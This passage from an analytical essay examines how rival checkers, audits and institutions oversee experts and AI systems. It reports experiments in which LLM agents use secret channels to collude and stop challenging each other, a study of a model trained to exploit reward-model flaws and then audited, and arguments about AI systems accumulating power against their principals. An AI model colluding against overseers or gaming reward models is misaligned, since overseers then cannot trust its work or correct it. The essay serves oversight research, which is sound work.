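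The method also needs a way to confirm that the evidence arrived, one the agents cannot tamper with. A computer can check that a log is complete or that a program has passed its tests more easily than it can check whether a surgeon has given good enough reasons for an operation. Luo and colleagues exclude rules whose evidence takes judgement to assess. They trained and tested the agents on one kind of rule, in pairs, and on only ten new sets of tasks. Nothing in the experiment gave an agent a lasting goal that it could advance by protecting its partner, so we can learn little from the result about the deliberate plots that Yudkowsky fears.

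### Planning to collude and doing it

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing worked together against the test, according to an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models. The incident affected the AI company Hugging Face. Experiments suggest that agents often talk in ways that look collusive without gaining anything from it.

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied teams of agents with a shared goal, such as dividing up the work on a software project. They gave two members of each team a private channel, without suggesting that they use it against the others, and compared each team with an identical one without the channel. An AI judge rated how collusive the conversations looked, from 0 to 5. The researchers also calculated how close each agent came to the best result it could have achieved, given what the others did, and whether the pair came closer than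 the rest of the team.

Across 19 models, the private channel raised the average rating for collusive talk by 0.51 points, far more than chance would explain. The pair's average advantage rose by 0.31, but the margin of error ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no gain. The pair's advantage increased with 11 of the 19 models, about as many as one would expect by chance. Nakamura and colleagues found a significant gain in a larger test of GPT-4.1 mini, but they had picked that model because its first result looked large.

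Even deliberate collusion could fail. When Nakamura and colleagues told the pair to maximise its joint reward, its advantage rose with 15 of the 19 models. But colluding agents based on Kimi K2 missed better options, even when they moved first. In a simulated hospital, colluders succeeded more reliably when one of them controlled the shared supplies. An overseer with limited time might do better to watch that agent than to read every conversation.

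An overseer who reads only the messages would accuse some pairs that do no harm and miss others that gain an advantage without saying anything suspicious. In the experiment, models whose conversations looked more collusive did not gain more. The private channel gave the pair an extra way to communicate, so some of its effect may have come from better coordination rather than secrecy. The agents were also teammates, and none had the job of finding fault with another.

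### Allies who stop challenging each other

The card game Liar's Bar comes closer to checking. Players lay cards face down and claim that they match a target card, and only the next player can challenge the claim. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, used the game to study competing agents. They offered a player either a secret channel to one other player or secret hints for the two of them, and explicitly described the offer as unfair to everyone else. The alliance began only if the chosen partner also agreed.

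Allies who used the secret channel checked each other much less. Their rate of challenging fell from 98 to 31 per cent, and their average score tripled, although they bluffed only slightly more often than before. About three-quarters of their secret messages included a promise not to challenge. This is collusion, because the allies exchanged favours at the other players' expense. It was easy to arrange because a player whose next opponent was an ally faced no other check. However, Zeng and Rudzicz tested play with only four small models, and those models weren't checking carefully even before the alliances formed, since they challenged almost every claim.

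In a wider test, ten of twelve models accepted both the secret channel and the hints at least 98 per cent of the time. The table shows how three models responded to different descriptions of the channel.

| How the offer described the channel | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-72B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret and unfair to other players | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Private, in neutral wording | 100% | 58% | 100% |
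| With ethical concerns about using it | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some of this willingness may be deference to whoever runs the game. When the offer no longer appeared to come from the game's designer, GPT-4.1 accepted the channel only 52 per cent of the time, and a small Qwen model went from always accepting it to always refusing. Agents might be warier of a similar offer from a stranger. But a stranger who wanted them to collude would not describe the offer as unfair, and newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted the channel when the offer was worded neutrally, though they had refused it when the offer called it unfair.

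One unwilling partner stopped most of GPT-4.1's alliances. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of secret hints, but 97 per cent of the time it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner. Claude refused every invitation, so only 3 per cent of the offers led to an alliance. A developer could not rely on Claude to refuse in general, though. It still refused when the offer merely stopped calling the advantage unfair, but it took the secret channel every time the whole offer was worded neutrally.

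## Whether separate checkers make separate mistakes

Checkers who would never collude can still approve the same bad work, because they may all overlook the same fault. Rewarding them for exposing mistakes does little to prevent this, because they cannot expose a mistake they do not see.

Suppose two checkers each miss 10 per cent of faults. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1 per cent. In general, the share that both miss is

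p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where p is the share each one misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if their misses are unrelated and 1 if they always miss the same faults. At 0.5, both miss 5.5 per cent. The second checker then catches only 45 per cent of the faults that got past the first, although she catches 90 per cent of faults overall.

Checkers who have never met or trained together can still make correlated mistakes, because some faults are harder to see than others. Say a fifth of all faults are subtle and the rest are obvious. Each checker catches every obvious fault and has an even chance of catching each subtle one, regardless of whether the other catches it. Each then misses 10 per cent of all faults, and both miss 5 per cent, five times the 1 per cent expected if their mistakes were independent. The first checker misses only subtle faults, so the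 second checker's ability to catch every obvious one doesn't help.

### What a changed diagnosis shows

*Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (2017) examined the records of 286 patients whom primary care practices had referred to the Mayo Clinic in 2009 and 2010. The final diagnosis matched the original for 12 per cent of patients, refined it for 66 per cent and was distinctly different for 21 per cent. A Mayo Clinic press release presented the comparison as a way to measure diagnostic error. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *20 percent of patients with serious conditions are first misdiagnosed study says* counted the changed diagnoses as mistakes by the first doctors.

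A changed diagnosis shows only that two sets of doctors disagreed, since the centre itself made the final diagnosis. Suppose two doctors are each right 88 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes. In about 21 per cent of cases only one of them will be right, and in half of those cases the second doctor will be wrong.

The centre's doctors were probably right more often than that, because they had specialist knowledge and could order more tests. Symptoms may also have become clearer by the time they saw the patient, so the first doctor may have judged reasonably on the evidence she had. A matching diagnosis doesn't prove that both doctors were right, since the same symptom could have misled them both. Practices also tend to refer the patients who puzzle them, so ordinary diagnoses would probably change less often.

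### Needless fillings in Zurich

Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, avoided this uncertainty by using a patient whose condition they knew. Four dentists independently agreed that he had a small patch of early decay that should not be filled. He then visited 180 randomly chosen dentists in the Swiss canton of Zurich and showed each the same X-ray.

Fifty of the dentists, or 28 per cent, recommended at least one filling. Between them they proposed to fill at least 13 different teeth, and their estimates averaged 535 Swiss francs. Some may have made honest mistakes, but spare time seems to have mattered too. The dentists who recommended fillings could offer an appointment after about six working days on average, compared with ten for the others.

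If the patient had consulted two of these dentists at random, both would have recommended a filling only about 8 per cent of the time, so a second opinion would have protected him fairly well. But the experiment involved only one patient, and some patients' X-rays might mislead most dentists while others mislead almost none. In that case, across many patients, a second dentist would repeat the first one's bad advice more often than her overall error rate suggests.

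Whether dentists make separate mistakes affects whether a second opinion is worth its price. A consultation cost about 93 francs. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that a patient who has been told to have a filling should pay for a second opinion if, before the first one, he thought his chance of needing a filling was below 47 per cent. They assume that dentists never overlook a tooth that needs filling, and that the second dentist recommends a needless filling 28 per cent of the time, whatever the first one said. If the second dentist instead repeated the first one's needless advice 55 per cent of the time, the threshold under their formula would be 31 per cent.

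### How a second opinion changes the first

The prospect of a second opinion did not clearly make the Zurich dentists more careful. On half of his visits, the patient mentioned that he had sent his X-ray to a website where dentists give free advice and was waiting for a reply. Of the dentists who heard this, 27 per cent recommended a filling, compared with 29 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gottschalk and colleagues suggest that dentists may have expected to be able to justify their advice whatever reply the patient got. The number of other dentists nearby made no significant difference either.

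Laboratory evidence is more encouraging. Gottschalk and colleagues cite an experiment, *Second Opinions in Markets for Expert Services*, in which introducing second opinions significantly reduced needless treatment.

In theory, second opinions can also encourage bad advice. *When Second Opinions Hurt* (Liu and Sanyal, 2011) models a government that asks an expert whether to start a reform. Good experts know whether it will work, weak ones have less reliable information, and both want to look competent. If the government always completes the reforms it starts, a weak expert who wrongly recommends one is always exposed. If it cancels a reform after a discouraging second opinion, nobody learns whether the reform would have worked, and the second opinion might have been the mistaken one. The possibility of cancellation therefore leads weak experts to recommend reform more often.

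Liu and Sanyal find that a second opinion can leave the government worse off. This happens when weak experts know little and the second opinion is moderately reliable, but still good enough for the government to follow. The government might do better to promise to ignore second opinions, if that promise were credible. The same problem could arise in medicine, because a patient who cancels an operation after a second opinion may never find out whether she needed it.

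### Programs that fail together

To measure how often separate experts make the same mistake, researchers need many cases with known answers, which software can provide. Engineers proposed making critical programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions and following the majority. The Airbus A310 airliner used a related method for its slats and flaps, with two programs and an automatic disconnection if their results differed too much.

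Majority voting works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether they do. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately but followed the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared their outputs with those of a trusted version.

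Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1 per cent of tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 tests, and one from the University of California failed on all of them.

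Some students made the same mistakes in geometry. A program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The student with the most experience of similar systems made several of the same mistakes as other students.

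About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of the problem may have been hard for everyone, and that testing may catch individual slips more easily than shared misconceptions, leaving a disproportionate number of shared faults. If so, a checker who sees work only after others have tested it may add less than her usual record suggests. Knight and Leveson caution that they studied a single small program, and that writing several versions may still be worthwhile even if they don't fail independently.

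Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the initial tests. Out of a million further tests, there were 429 that two or more of these programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

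Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote of three programs failed 131 times. If the programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed less than once. Voting corrects a program's mistake only when the other two programs are right. About 68 per cent of the possible trios never failed, so the others must have failed about 416 times each, on nearly all the tests where any two programs failed together.

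Programs can look very different and still fail on the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) therefore proposes separate measurements for how differently AI-written programs are built and for whether they fail together.

### Whether stronger AI models err more alike

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one set of questions, each with three wrong answers, the average pair among 71 models matched 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random. On another set, mostly with ten options, pairs among 349 models matched 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance.

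Models from the same company gave the same wrong answers more often, as did models with the same basic design. But accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes as each other, even when they came from different companies. Company names are therefore not a reliable guide to which models resemble each other. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer over 99.8 per cent of the time when both were wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

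Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that covers all questions, including those that only one model gets wrong. It is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their mistakes were independent. Suppose two models are each right 80 per cent of the time on questions with five options. By chance, both will be right on 64 per cent of questions and give the same wrong answer on another 1 per cent, so chance agreement is 65 per cent. If they actually agree on 79 per cent, κ is (0.79 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or 0.4. The full version of κ also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

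Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with the others in its band that came from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, in line with the results of Kim and colleagues.

Some of this pattern could come from the questions. Strong models tend to fail only on hard questions, where one wrong answer may be especially tempting. If the answer key is wrong, strong models that agree on the true answer will also seem to share a mistake. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty probably isn't the main cause. But both papers tested now-outdated models on multiple-choice questions, so the trend may not continue.

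### Judges that favour similar models

An AI judge that makes the same mistakes as another model will mark those mistakes as correct. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, approved 71 per cent of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the smaller Qwen model scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the same questions, with 41 per cent to Llama's 51.

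All nine judge models gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. The result is only a correlation, because nobody knows how to make one model less similar to another without also changing its abilities. This bias doesn't require loyalty or collusion between the models, and using a different model as the judge doesn't necessarily prevent it.

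Kim and colleagues describe a related problem for developers who use one model's answers as the answer key for grading others. The judge model overrates models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepts the mistakes they share with it. It underrates stronger models because it marks their right answers wrong on questions it gets wrong itself. A developer who uses an older model to check a newer one can therefore expect it to reject some good work and accept some shared mistakes.

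### How much a panel of AI judges is worth

A developer might hope to solve this with a panel. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, their combined vote is about as reliable as that of

n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

independent judges. However large the panel, this number can never exceed 1/ρ. Three papers from 2026 apply this idea to panels of AI judges: *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns the labelling of products for online shops, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026). The last column of the table follows from the formula.

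| Source | Judges on the panel | Average correlation of errors | Equivalent independent judges | Limit for a panel of any size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 (implied) | 3.5 | 4.9 |

Unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were right on 290 questions and all nine were wrong on 51. If they had made mistakes independently, they would have been expected to all be wrong on fewer than one question. As many as 15 per cent of the panel's unanimous verdicts may therefore have been wrong.

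Mixing model families helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family improved the panel more than giving an existing model new instructions. The panel also did better than any single member. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* finds that changing the family, the style of instructions or the random starting point of training does not eliminate shared errors.

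### What diversity gains and costs

Suppose a developer's best checker misses 10 per cent of faults. If the developer adds another that is just as good, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both checkers will miss the same 5.5 per cent of faults. Adding instead a weaker checker that misses 30 per cent of faults, but whose misses are unrelated to the first one's, would reduce this to 3 per cent. The weaker checker is the better addition if the correlation between its misses and the first one's is below about 0.18.

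This calculation assumes that either checker can stop the work. Under a majority vote, adding weak checkers can increase the share of faults missed, even if their mistakes are independent. If two checkers that each miss 30 per cent of faults join the best one, the majority misses 13 per cent, more than the best checker would miss alone. A weaker checker may also raise more false alarms, which the developer has to investigate or ignore.

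Kim and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they simulated firms using language models to rank job applicants. The firms more often hired the applicants whom human raters thought best when they used the latest models from five companies than when each firm picked a model at random. The latest models' mistakes were more alike, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

A different model can still contribute knowledge that a more capable one lacks. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones, and the larger models improved more on tasks where the two had initially made different mistakes. Larger models trained on the correct answers still got some questions wrong. When a smaller model had got those questions right, a larger model trained on its answers got 42 per cent of them right. But the smaller models had already specialised in these tasks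 and were about 4 points more accurate than the larger ones at the start, so the experiment does not show that a less accurate checker would be as useful.

Varying the evidence may help more than varying the checkers. All the Zurich dentists saw the same X-ray. If it had been misleading, a second X-ray would have helped more than another dentist looking at the first one. The AI programmers worked from one specification, so any ambiguity in it could mislead every model. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project whose engineers found faults in two independently written specifications by comparing them before programming began. They also recommend studying which failures separate versions are likely to share and designing against them, as hardware engineers do, instead of relying on chance to make the versions different.

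A developer can estimate how often checkers fail together by planting faults and counting how many they all miss. This becomes impractical when failures must be extremely rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the reliability life-critical systems require, experiments cannot justify assuming that separate programs fail independently. For example, to confirm that two checkers together miss only one dangerous plan in a million, a developer would need to test them on several million dangerous plans. The planted plans would also have to be as hard to spot as real ones.

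## Who sets up the contest and acts on its result

Someone has to choose the checkers, decide what they may see, and then act on their findings or ignore them. Two American cases show why it matters who does this. In 1976 the CIA let a rival team attack its estimates of Soviet strength, and the team exaggerated the threat. In 2002 a military command hired a red team for a large war game and restricted it after it won.

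### A rival team chosen for its views

National Intelligence Estimates give the President the US intelligence agencies' joint judgements. In the mid-1970s a board of outside advisers to the President believed that these estimates understated Soviet progress in strategic weapons, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*. The board wanted a competing assessment, but William Colby, the director of central intelligence, refused because he could not see how an ad hoc group would be more thorough than the agencies. His successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to try it.

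The government's own analysts became Team A and a panel of outside experts became Team B. Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE* describes Team B's members as hardline. A critic quoted in Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel* claims that conservatives devised the exercise to end détente and arms talks. Whatever the motive, people who suspected that the estimates were too low got a review panel that already agreed with them.

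Team B credited the Soviet Union with "a large and expanding Gross National Product" and expected it to build up its forces rapidly. The online encyclopedia article *Team B* quotes Raymond Garthoff, a scholar who reviewed the episode after the government had declassified most of the records and concluded that virtually all of Team B's criticisms were wrong. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives 5.1* (2025) is more sympathetic. It endorses Team B's complaint that analysts looked at each Soviet weapons programme in isolation, and lists this among several failings, some of which it says still affect American assessments. Team B could have been right about the analysts' methods and still have produced worse estimates than the analysts did.

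The choice of members also made the report weak evidence, because a panel picked for its suspicions is likely to confirm them whether or not they are right. Suppose the hardliners had a 95 per cent chance of calling the estimates too low if they were too low, and an 85 per cent chance if they were not. A president who started with even odds should then have raised his probability that the estimates were too low only to 53 per cent. The opposite finding would have been stronger evidence. If the same panel had found the estimates sound, he should have become 75 per cent confident that they were not too low.

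Nobody was in a good position to judge between the two teams. The Senate Intelligence Committee examined their procedures but did not try to decide which estimate was right. The dispute still had political effects. According to Militarist Monitor's critic, someone leaked the exercise to the press before the 1976 election, and Team B's reports became the intellectual basis for the arms build-up that began under President Carter and accelerated under President Reagan.

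### A red team that won too early

Millennium Challenge 2002 was a $250 million exercise in which the US Joint Forces Command tried out new ways of fighting. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the red team, which played the enemy. OODA Loop, a security news site, recounts that early in the game he decided to strike first at a fleet of 16 American warships and amphibious vessels. The simulated attack succeeded, and the organisers put the fleet back into play.

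Restarting was reasonable, because the exercise had other purposes and the troops taking part would have learned little from going home early. But the organisers then limited what the red team could do. According to Van Riper, they ordered his side to switch on its anti-aircraft radar so that the Americans could destroy it, and not to shoot at aircraft bringing in troops. *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), written that August, warned that limits on the red team's freedom could affect how the command evaluated its concepts. The command later admitted in its own report that it had constrained the red team until the ending was scripted.

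The command's deputy commander nevertheless announced that the exercise had validated the concepts. War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming* says that this claim led Van Riper to go public, and that the command never released an independent analysis. Van Riper called the exercise "rigged". A researcher asked for the official report in 2013, and the Pentagon took eleven years to release part of it, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024). The journalist who obtained the report thinks its findings foreshadowed problems that American forces met in Iraq from 2003.

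Van Riper's team had met the other conditions for a useful check. It was willing to attack, it found a weakness, and it demonstrated it in a way anyone could understand. But the command promoting the concepts also ran the game and announced the result. Van Riper could at least go to the press, and he had been retired since 1997, so he risked less than a serving officer. A principal who wants to learn from a red team can settle the rules before play begins and have someone outside the command report what happened.

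War on the Rocks advises organisers never to claim that a single war game has validated anything. A war game can expose a bad idea, but beating a red team may only mean that the team was weak or, as here, had to follow orders.

### Assigned critics and sincere ones

An organisation with no dissenters can order someone to act as one. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has tested whether such a devil's advocate works as well as a person who really disagrees. She describes one experiment in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case, and learned that two others in her group also favoured a low sum. A third either agreed or argued for a high sum. In some groups this dissenter appeared sincere, and in others the experimenter had openly asked him to play devil's advocate.

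The dissenter made the same arguments in both versions, because the researchers had written them in advance. The participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had heard a devil's advocate tended to think of further support for the opinion they already held, while those who had heard a sincere dissenter tended to think more widely.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced, and varied what the group knew about the devil's advocate's real opinion. Sincere dissenters did better than devil's advocates even when the group knew that the advocate believed what she was arguing. Listeners may discount an argument if they know the speaker would have made it anyway, or they may admire someone who disagrees without being told to.

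Varol (2018) goes too far in concluding that appointing a devil's advocate "doesn't work". Nemeth and colleagues measured how dissent affects other people's thinking, but a principal may care more about whether the critic finds a fault. A hired hacker who reads a director's email has shown a flaw in the company's security, whether or not she believed the security was poor. Sincerity matters more when a checker can offer only arguments.

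A sincere critic can still be wrong. Team B's members probably believed what they wrote. A principal who wants real dissenters therefore needs to look for them on more than one side. Among AI systems, a debater that has to defend an assigned answer is a devil's advocate, while a critic that may agree or disagree is closer to a sincere dissenter, if it is honest.

### Searching a model for a planted objective

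An employer can test a red team by giving it a system with a known fault. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this with a language model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

AI developers often train a model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. In one experiment, researchers wrote documents describing invented flaws in such reward models, trained a language model on the documents, and then trained it to exploit some of the flaws. The model learned the more general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. It even exploited flaws that it had encountered only in the documents.

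Four teams who did not know about this objective then investigated the model, and three of them found it. Their methods included attacks designed to make the model reveal the objective, searches of its training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into patterns that people can more easily interpret. These three teams had access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not find the objective.

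Access probably explains much of the difference, but four teams are too few to separate its effect from that of skill or luck. The search was also easier than a real one might be. The training data contained documents about the flaws the model had learned to exploit, so a team could discover the objective by reading them. If a model developed an unwanted goal by accident, its training data would not contain such documents.

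The organisers also wanted the auditors to do their best. They supplied the access, and no team stood to lose a client by reporting a problem. A company that has spent heavily on a model and wants to release it next month may be less helpful to its auditors.

### Who audits AI developers

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. California's and New York's laws on advanced AI models don't require them, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue. From January 2028, each must hire an auditor every year.

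The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the auditor's findings. These rules prevent an open bribe, but the developer can still hire someone else next year, so an auditor who wants to keep the work has a reason to be lenient. Gujarat's pollution auditors became more accurate under a system that also stopped factories from choosing their auditors and had others recheck the readings.

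The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require her to read them on its premises and forbid her to copy them or take notes. The Act does not specify whether she can examine a model's weights or training data, which the successful teams in the auditing game had. She may not need them, because her task is to establish whether the company has complied with the Act, including the safety framework it wrote for itself, which could be weak even if the company follows it fully.

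The auditor's report must describe any serious departures from the rules, her methods and her conflicts of interest. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report. It may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security or public safety from the copy, which also goes to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. They can ask to see the report itself, but the developer may make the same kinds of cuts to it. The auditor may therefore know more than the officials who can punish the developer, though she has no power to punish it herself.

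A bad audit does not itself carry a penalty, and a developer does not need a clean one to release a model. The attorney general can sue a developer that skips the audit, misleads the public about its compliance or breaks its own framework, but nobody else can sue under the Act. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the Act covers, the first fine would be at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Developers may worry more about publicity than about the fine, so the edits to the published report are important.

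The Act also protects employees who work on the most serious risks. A developer may not punish them for reporting a substantial danger to the public or a violation of the Act, or use a contract to prevent such reports. They can go to the attorney general at any time, without the company first hiring them as auditors. They may know where to look, but their careers and friendships are inside the company.

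California has started by regulating AI auditors. In September 2026 its governor signed two bills on independent evaluation, CIO Dive reports. Senate Bill 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a public register of auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity.

Under AB 1405, someone still has to decide to commission an audit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes an early version as setting minimum standards for audits carried out under other state laws. Another pre-enactment summary, AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, mentions bans on conflicts of interest and on disclosing information without permission. Under the June 2026 version that CalMatters summarises, an auditor who broke the rules could be removed from the register and referred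 to the attorney general. That threat could offset the commercial incentive to be lenient if the state can detect lenient audits, which usually requires someone to repeat part of the work.

Other arrangements rest on promises. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports on an agreement between President Trump and six technology companies. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Earlier in September, Anthropic had committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI had promised to do the same. An evaluator who is there every day could notice much more than one who visits once a year. But unless the companies bind themselves further, they decide which evaluators to admit, what to show them, and whether to delay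 a model after a bad finding.

### The argument from institutions that govern experts

Supporters of setting AI systems against each other can point out that people already govern experts who know more than they do. Ministers direct nuclear engineers, and hospital boards dismiss surgeons. These arrangements would not work if the people in charge had to know as much as the experts.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a version of this argument. They think that power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, matters more than intelligence, and that people can limit an AI system's power without matching its intelligence. They see many familiar kinds of control between locking a system away and approving its every action. An organisation can audit a system before using it and periodically afterwards, monitor it for unusual behaviour, and give it only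 the access its task requires. They also expect regulation to slow the adoption of AI where mistakes would be serious. A regulator can demand evidence that a medical device works without knowing how to build one.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that such institutions tend to govern the most cautious users. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals arranging it. A hospital cannot audit a system it doesn't know its doctors are using. The AI Futures Project accepts that control is valuable while AI systems are close to human ability, because it allows time for something better, but doubts that AI will stay at that level.

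Robin Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* answers Christiano's fear that increasingly capable AI systems would end up serving their own ends at humanity's expense. Hanson replies that economists have found many things that make agents harder to control, but that intelligence is not one of them. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and those agents earn modest agency rents, which are earnings beyond what it would otherwise take to hire them. Such rents can arise when an employer cannot see everything that a worker knows and does. The two loan assessors' expected gain of 2.67 each was an agency rent.

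Hanson's example is a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He doubts that the child would be worse off with more capable advisers to choose from. Louis XIV inherited the French throne at four and ruled for decades, but Edward V of England inherited his at twelve and lost it within three months to the uncle appointed to protect him. The uncle owed his success to soldiers, allies and high office at least as much as to cleverness, which supports Hanson's doubt. Edward's case also shows that a child can safely rely on advisers only while somebody is able to stop them from taking power.

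In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) examined whether the economic research supports Hanson. Despite a long search and conversations with specialists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models make both parties perfectly rational, so they can't show what happens when only the agent is. Most also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, which rules out an AI system doing something harmful that nobody had thought of.

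Carlier and Davidson also argue that rents measure the wrong thing. A guard who earns an ordinary rent could still save his wages, buy a gun and shoot his employer. Christiano told them that his scenario requires only rents of normal size. In it, AI systems could accumulate money and influence through ordinary work, and the danger would come from how they later used both.

Carlier and Davidson had written that Hanson saw the research as strong evidence against extremely high rents. In the discussion of their article, he denied having said this. He had said that people who expect AI to be radically different from other agents should have to argue for it. He added that critics can say of any economic theory that it relies on unrealistic assumptions. That is a fair reply to general scepticism about models, but Carlier and Davidson object specifically that the models leave out a principal who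 understands much less than the agent, which is the feature in dispute. They do think that economists could usefully build new models of it. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) similarly argues that economists had already defined several kinds of deception that AI researchers have recently renamed.

Most existing models also assume that somebody will enforce contracts. In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Stuart Armstrong points out that human agents betray their principals when they can get away with it, so Hanson's argument depends on institutions or rivals to stop them. Carlier and Davidson think enforcement is plausible while AI systems are about as capable as people, or if other powerful AI systems do the enforcing. They add that people would stop using systems they could not hold to an agreement. One commenter doubted this because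 people might not notice the problem in time.

### How much of the control comes from rivalry

A surgeon who deceives her patients risks a lawsuit, the loss of her licence and, in the worst cases, prison. The hospital controls her salary and can lock her out of the building. She could not resist the police even if she were the best surgeon in the country. These restraints do not depend on competition from other surgeons, so they would still exist if she were the only one in town.

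A court that wants to punish a surgeon usually needs another surgeon to explain what she did wrong. Rivalry between experts helps to produce that information, and law, money and force give it consequences. Each achieves little without the other. Suppose a hospital notices 30 per cent of serious faults by itself and 80 per cent with a rival expert's help. If it acts on nine in ten of the faults it notices, the rival raises the share it corrects from 27 to 72 per cent. If it acts on only one in ten, the share rises from 3 to 8 per cent. Rivalry therefore can't be given a fixed share of the credit, because its effect depends on how often the hospital acts on the faults it notices.

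Earlier experiments suggest that rivalry often contributes less than it seems to. Boudreau and McCubbins's student experts lied to their jurors despite having an opponent, and a one-dollar fine did far more to keep them honest. In Gujarat, competing for customers made auditors lenient.

Institutions also employ many experts who are simply loyal. Most tax inspectors would not take a bribe, and most engineers do not want their bridges to fall down. The AI Futures Project points out that the CIA presumably has excellent computer security but still has to worry about whether its employees are Russian spies. Having experts check each other could not save an organisation that suspected all of them at once. A ministry can also hire people with different upbringings, so finding one disloyal official gives it little reason to suspect the next, but a developer that finds one disloyal copy of a model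 has reason to suspect every copy.

Human experts also usually know little outside their own fields. A surgeon who wanted to hide a pattern of needless operations might need an accountant to disguise the payments and a lawyer to answer the regulator, and either could expose her. A single AI system may know medicine, accounting and law, and so need no accomplices. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to limit each system's access would help, because a system that understands accounting still can't alter accounts it can't reach. But it could still anticipate what an accountant would look for.

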